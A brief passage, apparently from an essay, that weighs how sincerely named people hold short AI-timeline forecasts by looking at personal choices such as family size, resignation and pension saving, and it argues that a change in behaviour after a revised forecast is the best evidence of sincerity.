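Kokotajlo's choice ranks so high only because he has explained it. Many people stop at one child for other reasons, so an observer would learn nothing from the size of his family alone. Coxon's choice ranks above Blair's because he gave up something he had nearly earned, although he kept his OpenAI shares and became famous for resigning. Soares's pension would rank higher if more were known about his other savings.

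A change in behaviour that follows a change of forecast is better evidence of sincerity than any single choice, because it lets us compare people with their earlier selves. Kokotajlo decided against a second child as his timeline shortened, and a shorter timeline also led the parent working in San Francisco to live mostly apart from their family. Neither is likely to have become much more impatient or attention-seeking over the same period, so those traits probably don't explain the changes. It would be just as convincing if people who moved their forecasts later started paying into their pensions again.
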